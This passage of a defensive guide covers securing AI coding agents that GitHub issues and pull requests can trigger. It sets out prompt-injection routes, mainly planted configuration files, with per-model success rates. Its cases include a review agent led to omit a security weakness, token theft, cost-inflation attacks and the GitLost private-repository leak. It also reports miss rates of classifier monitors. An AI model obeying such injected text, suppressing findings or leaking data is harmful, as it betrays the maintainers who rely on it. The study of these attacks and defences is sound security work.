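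The table shows how many attacks succeeded through each route. It leaves out the tests of Cline's workflow and attacks that only ran up costs.

| Model | Instructions in a description or issue | Instructions in a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
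| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven of the nine models followed the configuration file. For those seven, the researchers compared putting each of the two attacks in the file with putting the same text in the description. In ten of the fourteen comparisons, the attack worked only from the file. The problem lies with the harness as well as the model, because once the harness has presented a stranger's file as the operator's instructions, the model has little basis for telling them apart.

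In one of the two attacks, a pull request added a security module with a known kind of weakness. It also added a configuration file with a note that another team would review that kind of code. Claude didn't report the weakness in its review, but did when the file was absent. The attack required no shell or stolen credential.

The researchers also tried both attacks with Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face. The configuration file worked in all five runs of each attack on both platforms. Instructions in the description failed on GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft succeeded in all five runs and the review manipulation in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the two kinds of text, but they didn't confirm this.

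The researchers calculated that an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a success rate as high as 43.4%, and an attacker can usually try more than five times. Rewording the attacks made no difference in a further check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where all ten versions of each attack worked in the configuration file and none worked in the description.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in the table, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed both configuration files. All three companies have since released newer models, which these results don't cover. An operator who relies on a model's resistance has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

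A model that ignores every injected instruction can still act on a false statement, and better models won't remove this limit. In Jha's tests, the late comment gave a false value for a release approval and contained no instruction. The maintainer's task was for Claude to copy the latest value into a file and publish the change, and Claude did so.

### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues next tested defences for workflows that review pull requests. They counted how many of nine attacks still worked and how many of five ordinary review tasks the agent could still complete.

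| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token in the project folder | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Accept only listed authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
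| The token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Those three plus the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The first measure, setting `persist-credentials: false`, is the easiest to recommend. By default, GitHub's standard step for downloading a project saves the job's token in the project folder, where an agent can read it. The setting prevents this, and it didn't cause any of the five tasks to fail. It doesn't protect other credentials, such as the key for the model provider.

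Restricting tools stopped the tested thefts but not the misleading reviews, because an agent can leave out a finding without shell access. In these tests, removing Markdown files blocked attacks through the three configuration files, which were all in that format. However, this also hides genuine documentation from the reviewer, and it would miss instructions in other file types, which agents are starting to load.

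With those three measures in place, the remaining attacks were a misleading instruction in the pull request's description and what the researchers call denial of wallet. In this second attack, a stranger submits a very long text so that the operator pays for the model to process it. A description of the maximum length, 65,536 characters, cost the operator $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused, and cost the attacker nothing. The researchers project that 100 such pull requests would cost the operator $32 to $111. Training the model to refuse can't fully prevent this, because the model has to process the text before it can refuse, so the harness needs to check the length first.

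The author filter stopped all nine attacks, but all nine came from accounts outside the list. It would not protect against a harmful configuration file already in the project or an attacker who took over a listed account. It also blocks honest contributors who are not on the list. GitHub can instead hold each outside contributor's workflow until a maintainer approves it. This prevents any harm or expense while the workflow waits, but after approval the agent is as exposed as before.

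None of these defence tests covered issues, which job A reads. The attack tests tried six combinations of an issue attack and a workflow, and one succeeded. In that test, Cline's agent, running on GPT-4o mini, revealed the names of private repositories. This is somewhat reassuring for triage with a recent model, but the researchers didn't test workflows on an operator's own machine, where a successful attack could reach much more.

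### The admission rule for job A

The maintainer wants bug reports from strangers, so requiring write access would defeat the purpose of job A. The job can accept issues from any personal account, as long as it can't do much harm with what it reads. The harness applies the following rule before it calls the model:

1. Verify GitHub's signature on the request, and accept only the event for a newly opened issue in the converter's repository.
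2. Look up the issue number in a stored list. If it is there, stop. Otherwise, add it and continue, so that neither a retry nor a replay can start a second triage job.
3. Refuse GitHub apps and the agent's own account. If a particular app needs access, admit that exact account instead of matching part of its name.
4. If the issue is longer than a set limit, such as 20,000 characters, leave it for the maintainer.
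5. Save the title, body, author and time from the signed request, and give job A this copy. Later edits and comments don't enter the job.
6. Put the saved text, marked as outside material, after the maintainer's fixed instructions. Nothing in the event may choose the model, the tools or where the reply goes.
7. Start job A without a shell and outside the project folder, so that it can't load a configuration file that another job or a stranger's branch left there. Let it search the project's public issues, reply to this one and suggest a label.

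Step 3 won't catch a program that uses an ordinary user account, as `adk-bot` did, so the maintainer has to add any such accounts to the refusal list by hand.

The dishonest reporter's issue would pass all of these checks, because it is a genuine event, comes from a personal account and is of normal length. Job A may then treat the report as true and recommend running the script, but under this rule it can only recommend. Running the script, writing a fix and scheduling the re-check each need a separate decision.

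## Deciding who authorises a follow-up task

Job A can recommend running the reporter's script, but something else has to decide whether the script runs. A bases its recommendation on the issue, which a stranger wrote. If the harness started job B whenever A marked a report as credible, anyone who could get A to mark their report that way could authorise their own script.

This remains true even if A resists every prompt injection, because a false but plausible report can still persuade it. Limiting A to a one-word answer doesn't help either. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a workflow that asks a source whether a draft has approval for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A "yes" can still expose confidential data if the source has no right to approve the release.

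Zhou and Zhang distinguish choosing within an existing permission from expanding it. If a user lets an agent send a report to a partner company's contact, a trusted directory can supply the contact's name. An instruction in a document to send a copy to someone else would expand the permission, which the document has no authority to do. Similarly, A can point out that an issue contains a script, or choose between jobs the maintainer has already allowed, but it can't allow new ones. Ziv Karliner, head of the security company Pillar Security, argues similarly in an SC Media commentary that a model's conclusion that an action would help with its task doesn't give it permission to act.

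A's recommendation should therefore be a staged request, a proposal that a job writes down for separate, trusted software to check and carry out later. There are five main ways to decide on such a request, and an operator can combine them.

| Who or what decides | What it stops in a hostile issue | Main cost | How a failure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list the operator wrote in advance | Any job that isn't on the list | It blocks useful jobs nobody foresaw | A listed job runs normally on hostile material |
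| The triggering party's own rights | Anything the stranger couldn't do directly | Strangers can't start B, C or D at all | The record names the agent's account instead of the stranger's |
| A person, for each request | Whatever that person recognises as harmful | Delay, and attention that fades with repetition | The record shows a valid approval |
| Fixed rules that check the request | Forbidden actions, excessive numbers and recognisable bad content | Someone has to write and update the rules | An allowed action carries harmful content |
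| A second model | Whatever that model recognises as harmful | Model usage and some wrong refusals | The record shows a passing verdict |

People usually discover wrong refusals when they notice that the work is missing. The failures in the last column are harder to find because their records look like those of an ordinary run.

### Listing the permitted jobs in advance

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the operator names the other workflows that an agent may start. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the software checks this list when it prepares the workflow, and rejects the workflow if the list includes one that doesn't exist or the workflow itself. By default, the agent can start one workflow per run. The operator can also restrict the inputs, for example by making the agent choose between "staging" and "production" instead of writing free text.

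If the image converter's list contains only B, C and D, a hostile issue can't make A start a release job, but it can still make A start B with a hostile script. Restricting the inputs partly solves this. If A can pass B only an issue number, and the harness takes the script from its own saved copy of the issue, A can't substitute another script or add instructions.

The main argument against fixed lists is that they block useful work nobody foresaw. For example, an honest reporter might describe a crash that happens only with an old version of an image library, and the maintainer may not have listed a job that installs that version. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* raises a similar objection to sandboxes, which need more configuration for each new capability.

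Users often deal with this by writing very broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent had allowed any shell command, and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

A request that isn't on the list can go to a person instead of being refused. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends forbidding a few actions, allowing ordinary work in the agent's own folder, and listing specific exceptions. Anything else needs a person's approval each time. NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, intends this as a rarely used fallback for cases nobody anticipated. The job with the old library would wait for the maintainer,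 who could add it to the list if similar requests kept arriving. The delay is usually acceptable for a bug report.

Asking the operator works as a fallback only if it stays rare. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people from outside the software industry write rules for a simulated assistant. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant later went beyond its task, the "ask" rules referred 199 actions to the participants, who approved 133. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered. An operator who chooses "ask" in most cases postpones the decisions and may make them less carefully later.

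### Using the triggering party's own rights

David C relayed a rule under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied its input. To apply it to follow-up tasks, the harness checks whether the person who triggered the event would have been allowed to do the task themselves.

A flaw called GitLost shows what this would prevent. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes how Noma Security took data from private repositories by posting a single issue in a public one. The issue led an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows to read the private code and, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, paste it into a public comment. The agent succeeded because it used its own permissions. A check against the rights of whoever posted the issue would have refused the request, since an outsider has no right to read a private repository.

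For the image converter, this test is too strict to use alone, because a stranger could never authorise B, C or D. It works better for a collaborator, who can already change the code and could reasonably ask for a fix.

The harness also needs to record who the original user was. GitHub offers two ways for an agent's workflow to start another. `call-workflow` runs the second workflow as part of the same run and keeps the original user's identity, while `dispatch-workflow` starts a separate run and loses it. For job D, which starts on a schedule, the harness would have to check the rights of whoever wrote the issue.

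GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a more flexible approach. Trusted software labels each piece of content by its source, so a collaborator's review comment counts as approved. A separate monitor uses the labels to allow or block the flow of information. An operator could use similar labels to let A start C automatically only if everything A had read came from collaborators.

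### Asking a person

Some systems always require a person's approval before an agent starts another job, even when they let it do other things freely. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which coding agents help run scientific workflows. In its default mode, the agent can read logs and edit the user's project files without asking, but the user must confirm every workflow submission, even if they have turned off prompts for routine shell commands. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, its system can also hold a request to start another workflow until a reviewer approves it.

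Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

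The low overall rate may exaggerate the problem, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful, and because Anthropic published the results to support its decision to make automatic approval the default. The drop during long sessions is harder to explain this way, since the testers were in the same artificial setting throughout.

Developers' own accounts also suggest they pay limited attention to permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they couldn't really tell what child agents were doing or which instructions the agents were following, which is a particular problem for anyone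 approving a chain of jobs.

Yan's participants did better when they had to approve every action. The 34 people in that group blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language with details such as the recipient or the amount. Another group saw prompts only for actions that a model had flagged. Although the model flagged all seven excessive actions, participants blocked only 53.9% of them and approved the rest.

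An approval prompt may leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent had automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

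Users may pay more attention when they are asked fewer, more substantial questions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in them, because they can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

For job B, the harness should show the maintainer the script itself, the exact command, and which files and network addresses the run can reach. The harness should write this prompt, because if A summarised the job, it could repeat the stranger's claim that the script is harmless.

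### Tying an approval to one exact action

An approval record should contain the exact command and its arguments, the folder in which it will run, and a hash of any script it runs. If a maintainer approves a request to "run the reporter's script" and the harness records only those words, the approval could also cover a different script that the reporter adds an hour later. Any change to the script changes its hash, so the harness can detect the change and refuse to run the script.

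Zhou and Zhang show how these details can disappear between one program and the next. In their example, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. But the agent's credential permits sending any mail, so the mail service can check it properly and still accept a different document addressed to Bob. They describe a proposed protocol, SUDP, that ties the user's approval to a standardised description of the operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the approved operation.

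Many tools also offer an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that this reduces interruptions but increases what the user is trusting without making that clear. NVIDIA's red team writes, "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." It wants a fresh approval every time an agent asks to do something that would break its isolation, such as opening a network connection.

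A command can stay the same while its effect changes. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test script the project contains at that moment. An agent under a stranger's influence could get approval for a harmless test, change the script, and run the same command again. Routine actions inside an enforced boundary can go ahead under a standing rule without a prompt for each step, but each exception needs its own approval.

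Salerno and colleagues also recommend that tools distinguish refusing one action from refusing the whole approach. If the maintainer doesn't want this reporter's code on the workstation, A shouldn't be able to ask again in different words. The harness can store the refusal with the issue number and reject later requests for B on that issue.

### Checking staged requests with fixed rules

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. GitHub's *Under the hood* and GitHub's *Security Architecture* describe how the system keeps the agent's proposals separate from the power to carry them out:

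1. Before any run, a compiler divides the workflow into stages. It fixes the permissions of each stage, what the stage may produce, and which later stage may use the result.
2. When an event arrives, one job checks the triggering person's role, and another step cleans the incoming text.
3. The agent runs with read access to GitHub. When it wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it records a structured request, and nothing on GitHub changes yet.
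4. The agent exits, leaving its requests in a file.
5. A second model examines the requests and any proposed code. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops before making any changes.
6. Fixed checks remove action types that the operator didn't allow and enforce limits on their number, such as three pull requests per run. They also filter the content, for example by removing secrets and links to unapproved sites.
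7. Separate jobs carry out the remaining requests. Each has only the write permission it needs, so a job that posts a comment can't change the code.

A stranger who wants to change the repository can do little with the agent's credentials, provided that the containers around the agent block its access to the credentials used in step 7. The system can also check all the requests together, once the agent can no longer respond to a refusal by trying something else. However, the agent can't use the result of a requested action in the same run.

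Requests to start other workflows or coding agents go through the same process, so these rules can govern follow-up tasks as well as comments. An operator has to check the defaults, though, because GitHub allows the agent to create one issue even if the workflow file has no section listing permitted writes.

GitLost shows the limits of such rules. A comment that exposes private source code to a stranger can pass every check, because commenting may be an allowed action, a single comment is within the limit, and the code doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a password or a suspicious link.

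Anthropic's cloud routines rely almost entirely on decisions made before the run. According to Anthropic, a routine runs without approval prompts. It can execute shell commands and use every tool in its connectors to services such as Slack, including tools that can write to those services. A new routine includes all of its owner's connectors by default. Its commits, Slack messages and entries in the issue tracker Linear appear under the owner's name, so a colleague may not realise that an agent wrote them.

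The owner can limit a routine by choosing its repositories, connectors and network access. By default, the routine can push code only to branches whose names begin with `claude/`, so someone can review the code before merging it. Slack messages are sent without this review. The list of runs shows a green status whenever a session ends without an infrastructure error, even if the task failed, so the owner has to open the run to see what the agent did.

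### Asking a second model

A second model can detect harmful requests that no rule covers. In GitHub's system, this model can block a request but can't grant new permissions, because any request it passes must still meet the fixed rules. It runs in a separate job without write access, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misleads one may also mislead the other.

Claude Code's auto mode gives a classifier model the authority to allow or block each tool call, which replaces most prompts to the user. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 sessions, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

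Other tests gave very different results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of a 17% miss rate on real traffic and describes an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that this test found an 81% miss rate across 128 scenarios. Anthropic later worked with the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions.

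| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Harmful actions it missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure for real traffic | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Apollo's attacks, before improvements | 12% |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Dangerous commands in the 1,053 sessions | 11% |

These rates aren't directly comparable. In the ambiguous tasks, the user's goal was clear but the limits of the permission weren't, and many risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier. A clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise. Follow-up tasks often resemble the ambiguous cases, because running a reporter's script may be what the maintainer wants or a serious mistake.

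A separate evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, measured how much an automatic reviewer helps against prompt injection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, followed 19.03% of the attacks with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer on. Against the three Claude models, no attack succeeded in auto mode and an average of 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of Claude's resistance in this test came from the models themselves.

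Even a low miss rate is a problem when a stranger can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of passing, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one of ten attempts passed. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but an attacker can learn from the ones that fail.

Event-triggered jobs create two further problems for this kind of reviewer. Auto mode checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, but in the image converter's chain, the request to run the script comes from a stranger, so the reviewer has to compare that request with the maintainer's fixed instructions instead. Claude Code also returns to manual prompts after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and nobody is there to answer them at night. The maintainer could use a second model to refuse suspicious requests, but shouldn't treat its approval as enough to run a stranger's code.

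### Checking again at each privileged step

An approval can become wrong before the job runs. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. In Shajari's design, every change to the agent's authority gets a new version number. The order carries the old number, so the program that sends orders rejects it and requires a new approval. Shajari tested the design with a simulated broker, which shows that it can work in software but not how well it would work in a real business.

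GitHub applies a simpler form of this check. The operator can require an issue to have certain labels before an agent can assign Copilot to it, and the software confirms that they are still present immediately before making the assignment. A maintainer can therefore stop the coding agent from starting by removing a required label.

Permission for one step also doesn't cover the next. Zhou and Zhang point out that reading a document, giving it to another service and sending it outside the organisation each need separate authorisation. Likewise, permission for job C to write a fix doesn't include permission to run the new code or merge it.

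When an approval covers a single run, the harness has to mark it as used and reserve the run in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the harness could both find the approval unused and start the job. If the harness then crashes, there may be no record of whether the script ran. Withdrawing the approval would prevent another attempt but wouldn't resolve that uncertainty, so the harness should record the outcome as unknown and let the maintainer decide whether to try again.

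### Authorising jobs B, C and D

The maintainer can now add the missing authorisers to the map. For B, the harness first applies fixed rules that limit A to one request per issue and require the script to come from the saved copy of that issue. A second model can then refuse an obviously harmful script. The maintainer sees only the requests that pass both checks, which keeps the number of prompts low.

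| Job | Who authorises it | What the authorisation covers | What the harness checks immediately before the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, reproduction | The maintainer, after reading the script | One run of the exact command and script | The hash matches, and the approval is unused and still valid |
| C, fix | The maintainer, by adding the label "confirmed" | One attempt to fix the saved issue on a new branch | The maintainer's account added the label, the label is still there, and C hasn't already used it |
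| D, re-check | A fixed rule, if the maintainer approved the repeat along with B | One run of the same command and script at 02:00 | The hash matches, the issue is open and unchanged, and the approval is unused and still valid |

If any check fails, the job doesn't start and the request waits for the maintainer. This matters most for D, because a reporter who edits the issue in the evening can no longer change what runs at night. The approval prompt for B lists the 02:00 run separately, so the maintainer approves two specific runs instead of giving general permission to run the script. The harness creates the scheduler entry itself, and D can't request another one.

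Job A can no longer start C by adding a label. It can suggest "confirmed" to the maintainer, but the harness won't apply that label for A. This works only if the agent has its own GitHub account and no job can use the maintainer's credentials. Otherwise, the reporter's script could add the label in the maintainer's name.

The maintainer may still misread the script that installs a Git hook and approve it. If B runs under the maintainer's account, it can then install the hook as before.

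## Giving each follow-up task fewer rights than its parent

The maintainer's approval of job B settles whether the reporter's script runs, but not what the script can reach while it runs. A mistaken approval does little harm if the script can only read the converter's code and write to a temporary folder. The harness therefore has to work out each job's rights before starting it. The usual rule is attenuation, in which a job passes on only part of its own rights:

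rights(child) = rights(parent) ∩ policy(trigger) ∩ needs(task)

The symbol ∩ means that the child gets only the rights found in all three sets: the parent's rights, the policy and the task's needs. Including the parent's rights stops rights from growing along the chain. The operator writes the policy in advance for each kind of event that can start a job. Including the task's needs removes any rights that the policy allows but this task won't use.

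*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule to a whole chain. A job's effective rights are those that every earlier job in the chain had, minus any that have expired, so a careless grant partway along can't restore a right that an earlier job lacked. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that makes a similar calculation for every operation instead of once at the start, so it can also account for a spent budget.

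The rights have to be specific. If the harness records only "write files", B and C have the same right, although B should write only to a temporary folder and C only to a new branch.

### The sets for jobs A to D

If the formula is applied literally, job B can't do its work. Job A can read the saved issue, search public issues, reply and suggest a label. B has to run a script, which A can't do, so the intersection excludes that right. The maintainer could give A a shell to pass on to B, but then the job that reads the stranger's text would have a shell again, as Cline's triage job did.

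Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) avoid this problem in *Authority Is Not a String* by keeping two sets of rights for an agent that coordinates others. The first contains the rights the agent can use itself, and the second limits the rights it can hand out. An agent that can only read can then give another agent permission to write, as long as the second set includes that permission.

For the image converter, the maintainer can set a single ceiling on rights for all chains that start from a new issue. The harness uses this ceiling in the formula instead of A's rights. B still runs because A recommended it, but its rights come from the maintainer. If B could start children, the harness would limit them to B's rights.

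Suppose the ceiling contains eight rights:

- **issue:** read the saved copy of this issue
- **search:** search the project's public issues
- **reply:** reply to this issue and suggest a label
- **code:** read a copy of the converter's code
- **script:** run the approved script once
- **scratch:** write to one temporary folder
- **branch:** write files on one new branch
- **tests:** run the converter's tests on new code

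The table shows what happens when jobs ask for too much, either by mistake or because a hostile issue has influenced the request.

| Job | Policy for its trigger | What the job asks for | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, triage | issue, search, reply | issue, search, reply, a shell | issue, search, reply |
| B, reproduction | code, script, scratch | code, script, scratch, network access | code, script, scratch |
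| C, fix | issue, search, code, branch | issue, code, branch, tests | issue, code, branch |
| D, re-check | code, script, scratch | code, script, scratch, reply | code, script, scratch |

A doesn't get a shell and B doesn't get network access, because neither right is in the ceiling. The ceiling includes running tests, but C can't run them because the maintainer's label authorises only writing a fix. C also loses the right to search, because the job's request didn't include it, although the policy allows it. D gets the same rights as B because it repeats B's work.

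A model can propose what its task needs, because exaggerating gains it nothing beyond what the ceiling and the policy both allow.

### Why the user account defeats the rule

The operating system doesn't know about the harness's table. If B runs under the maintainer's account, the system lets the script do whatever the maintainer can do. B's actual rights are then:

actual rights = rights in the harness's table ∪ rights of the account

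The symbol ∪ means that a right in either set is enough. The script can read the SSH keys and install a Git hook, although B's row allows neither.

This matters most for B and D, which run a stranger's code. A and C can act only through the harness's tools, so the harness can check each call before carrying it out, as long as the tools can't run other programs. Permission to run `pytest`, an example from Bouras and colleagues, also allows whatever project files it loads to run, as with `npm test`. B and D therefore need a sandbox or a separate account as well as a row in the table.

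A broad credential causes the same problem on a remote service. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but an older kind of personal access token that covers all of the user's repositories gives it about 40, 16 of which can write. A token limited to reading that one repository would be safer, but it would not let the assistant fix a failing build, which might be the next task.

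Excess rights of this kind are common. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows that found 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

### Tokens that carry fewer rights

When a job uses a remote service, the harness has to express the job's rights in a credential that the service checks. The simplest method is to issue a new token for each job, limited to one task and a short time. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* limits each set of rights to a single run, so a new event, or tomorrow's run of the same schedule, gets a new set. If job D needed a token, the harness should therefore create it at 02:00. A token created in the afternoon and stored with the scheduler entry would have to remain valid for hours, and anything that could read the entry could use it. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful, but doesn't prevent misuse during the run.

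**OAuth token exchange** lets a job trade a broad token for a narrower one. OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) explains why a chain of agents needs the exchange. A JSON Web Token, a common kind of token, is signed as a whole, so nobody can remove rights from it afterwards, and an agent with no other option passes on the entire token. With token exchange, the agent sends the token to the central authorisation server, asks for fewer rights and receives a new signed token for the child.

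This requires a network request at every step of the chain. Ibrahim and Li (2026) add in *Overlaying Governance* that the new token's contents are fixed too. The token stays the same even if circumstances change, and an agent may attempt an action that nobody considered when defining the available permissions.

**Macaroons** are tokens whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. They use the same kind of keyed hash as webhook signatures. The issuer starts with a secret, and each new restriction produces a new signature from the previous one:

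signature 0 = HMAC(secret, "request 412")

signature 1 = HMAC(signature 0, "project is image-converter")

signature 2 = HMAC(signature 1, "read only")

The token contains the three pieces of text and signature 2. To narrow the token's rights further, its holder adds another line and uses signature 2 as the key for the next signature. To remove "read only", the holder would need signature 1, which nobody can work out from signature 2. If someone just deletes the line, the signature no longer matches the remaining text. The issuer can detect this because it has the secret and can recalculate all the signatures.

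Narrowing a macaroon doesn't require a request to the central server, although services in Veski and colleagues' design still contact it to check each token. In their tests, narrowing was 30 times faster than token exchange, and their system used up to three times less bandwidth. The saving matters for an organisation with hundreds of cooperating agents, but probably not for four jobs on one workstation.

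Macaroons have two weaknesses that matter more here. Adding a restriction creates a new token and leaves the old one valid, so a child that can read its parent's token from a file can use that token instead of its own. The holder also decides whether to add any restrictions. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) therefore proposes that the owner of the data set a maximum for child agents' rights, which the holder can lower but not raise. The harness should handle tokens instead of the model. It should keep the parent's token, make a restricted copy and give the child only that copy.

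### A table of rights kept by the harness

When the harness runs the tools itself, it can store each job's rights in a table and look them up before every tool call, so no token has to leave the harness. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), each entry records who holds a right, what it permits, which entry it came from and whether it is still valid. Because each entry points to its parent, withdrawing one right also withdraws every right derived from it. If the maintainer cancels the approval for B, the harness can cancel D's repeat run in the same step.

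Bouras and colleagues tested this approach in a system called CapScope, which they built on an open-source coding agent called Pi. It works in four steps:

1. Before any agent reads the project, a model sees only the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary software checks this prediction and stores it as the ceiling. Nothing the agents read later can change it.
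3. When one agent delegates to another, it proposes a set of rights. The software keeps each proposed right that falls inside a right in the ceiling and drops the others. For example, it can narrow permission to write in `src/` to the single file `src/parser.py`, but can't do the reverse.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the table for the agent making the call.

In the researchers' example, one agent runs tests and another edits the code. An attacker has altered a test so that its output includes a fake notice with instructions to put a new signing key in an ordinary source file. The testing agent reads the notice and tries to make the change, but it doesn't have write access. A single policy for the whole task couldn't stop this, because it would have to allow the write access that the editing agent needs.

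In the experiment, agents repaired five small Python projects containing injected instructions. The researchers ran each form of authorisation 75 times.

| Authorisation | Runs in which the attack worked | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A standard list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
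| Separate rights for each agent (CapScope) | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The forbidden list barely helped because the attacks asked for ordinary actions, such as running one of the project's own tools. The model still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so CapScope didn't make the model more resistant. In most of those 34 runs the model tried repeatedly, which partly explains the longer times. Five runs also reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the average time.

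All three successful attacks came through the project's `AGENTS.md` file. Bouras and colleagues identify two ways an attack can still succeed, though only within the ceiling. An agent may receive a wider right than its task requires, such as access to a whole folder instead of one file. Injected text can also lead the delegating agent to request the right the attacker needs.

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the ceiling was too narrow to allow edits to the faulty file. In another two, the agent running the tests proposed the right correction, but it never reached the agent that had write access. In the other three, the tests passed but the run ran out of time.

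The experiment used one model and small tasks, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. It also relied on a trusted user request to set the ceiling. A job started by a stranger's issue has no such request, and basing the ceiling on the issue would let the stranger help choose the job's rights. The maintainer should therefore base the ceiling on fixed instructions for the trigger, as in the eight-item list above.

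*AgentCap* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller set of scenarios. Its system issued four rights where the usual approach gave the agent all eight, and it rejected all nine attempts to gain or reuse delegated rights. These tests show that the checks worked as designed, but they don't measure how often an attacker would bypass them.

### Information still passes between jobs

Attenuation limits what a job can do, but not what it learns from another job. *Subjects, Not Authors* acknowledges that a ceiling on a child's access doesn't limit what its parent tells it. For example, a job that can read private data but can't post anything could send that data as text to a job that can post but can't read the data itself. Together they could leak the data, even though each job's rights look harmless on their own.

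Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking authority and information separately. One record shows who gave each right to whom, and another shows where each piece of text came from and where it can go. The harness needs both records to decide whether an action is allowed and whether the text that prompted it should be able to trigger it.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest a simpler approximation in their elastic-privilege proposal, which they haven't tested. The system marks any session that has read untrusted text or private data, and the mark stays even after the session loses the right to read more. Child sessions inherit the mark, and the system refuses any new right that would complete a dangerous combination. This approach would miss data that reaches an unrelated job through a shared file.

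In the image converter example, C inherits the mark for untrusted text because it reads the saved issue. If the maintainer later wanted C to also read a private repository, the harness should block the same job from accessing the network or posting a reply.

### Four failures in OpenClaw

OpenClaw already had different levels of access for owners, other callers and child agents. In 2026, its developers fixed four flaws that let a caller or a child exceed its level.

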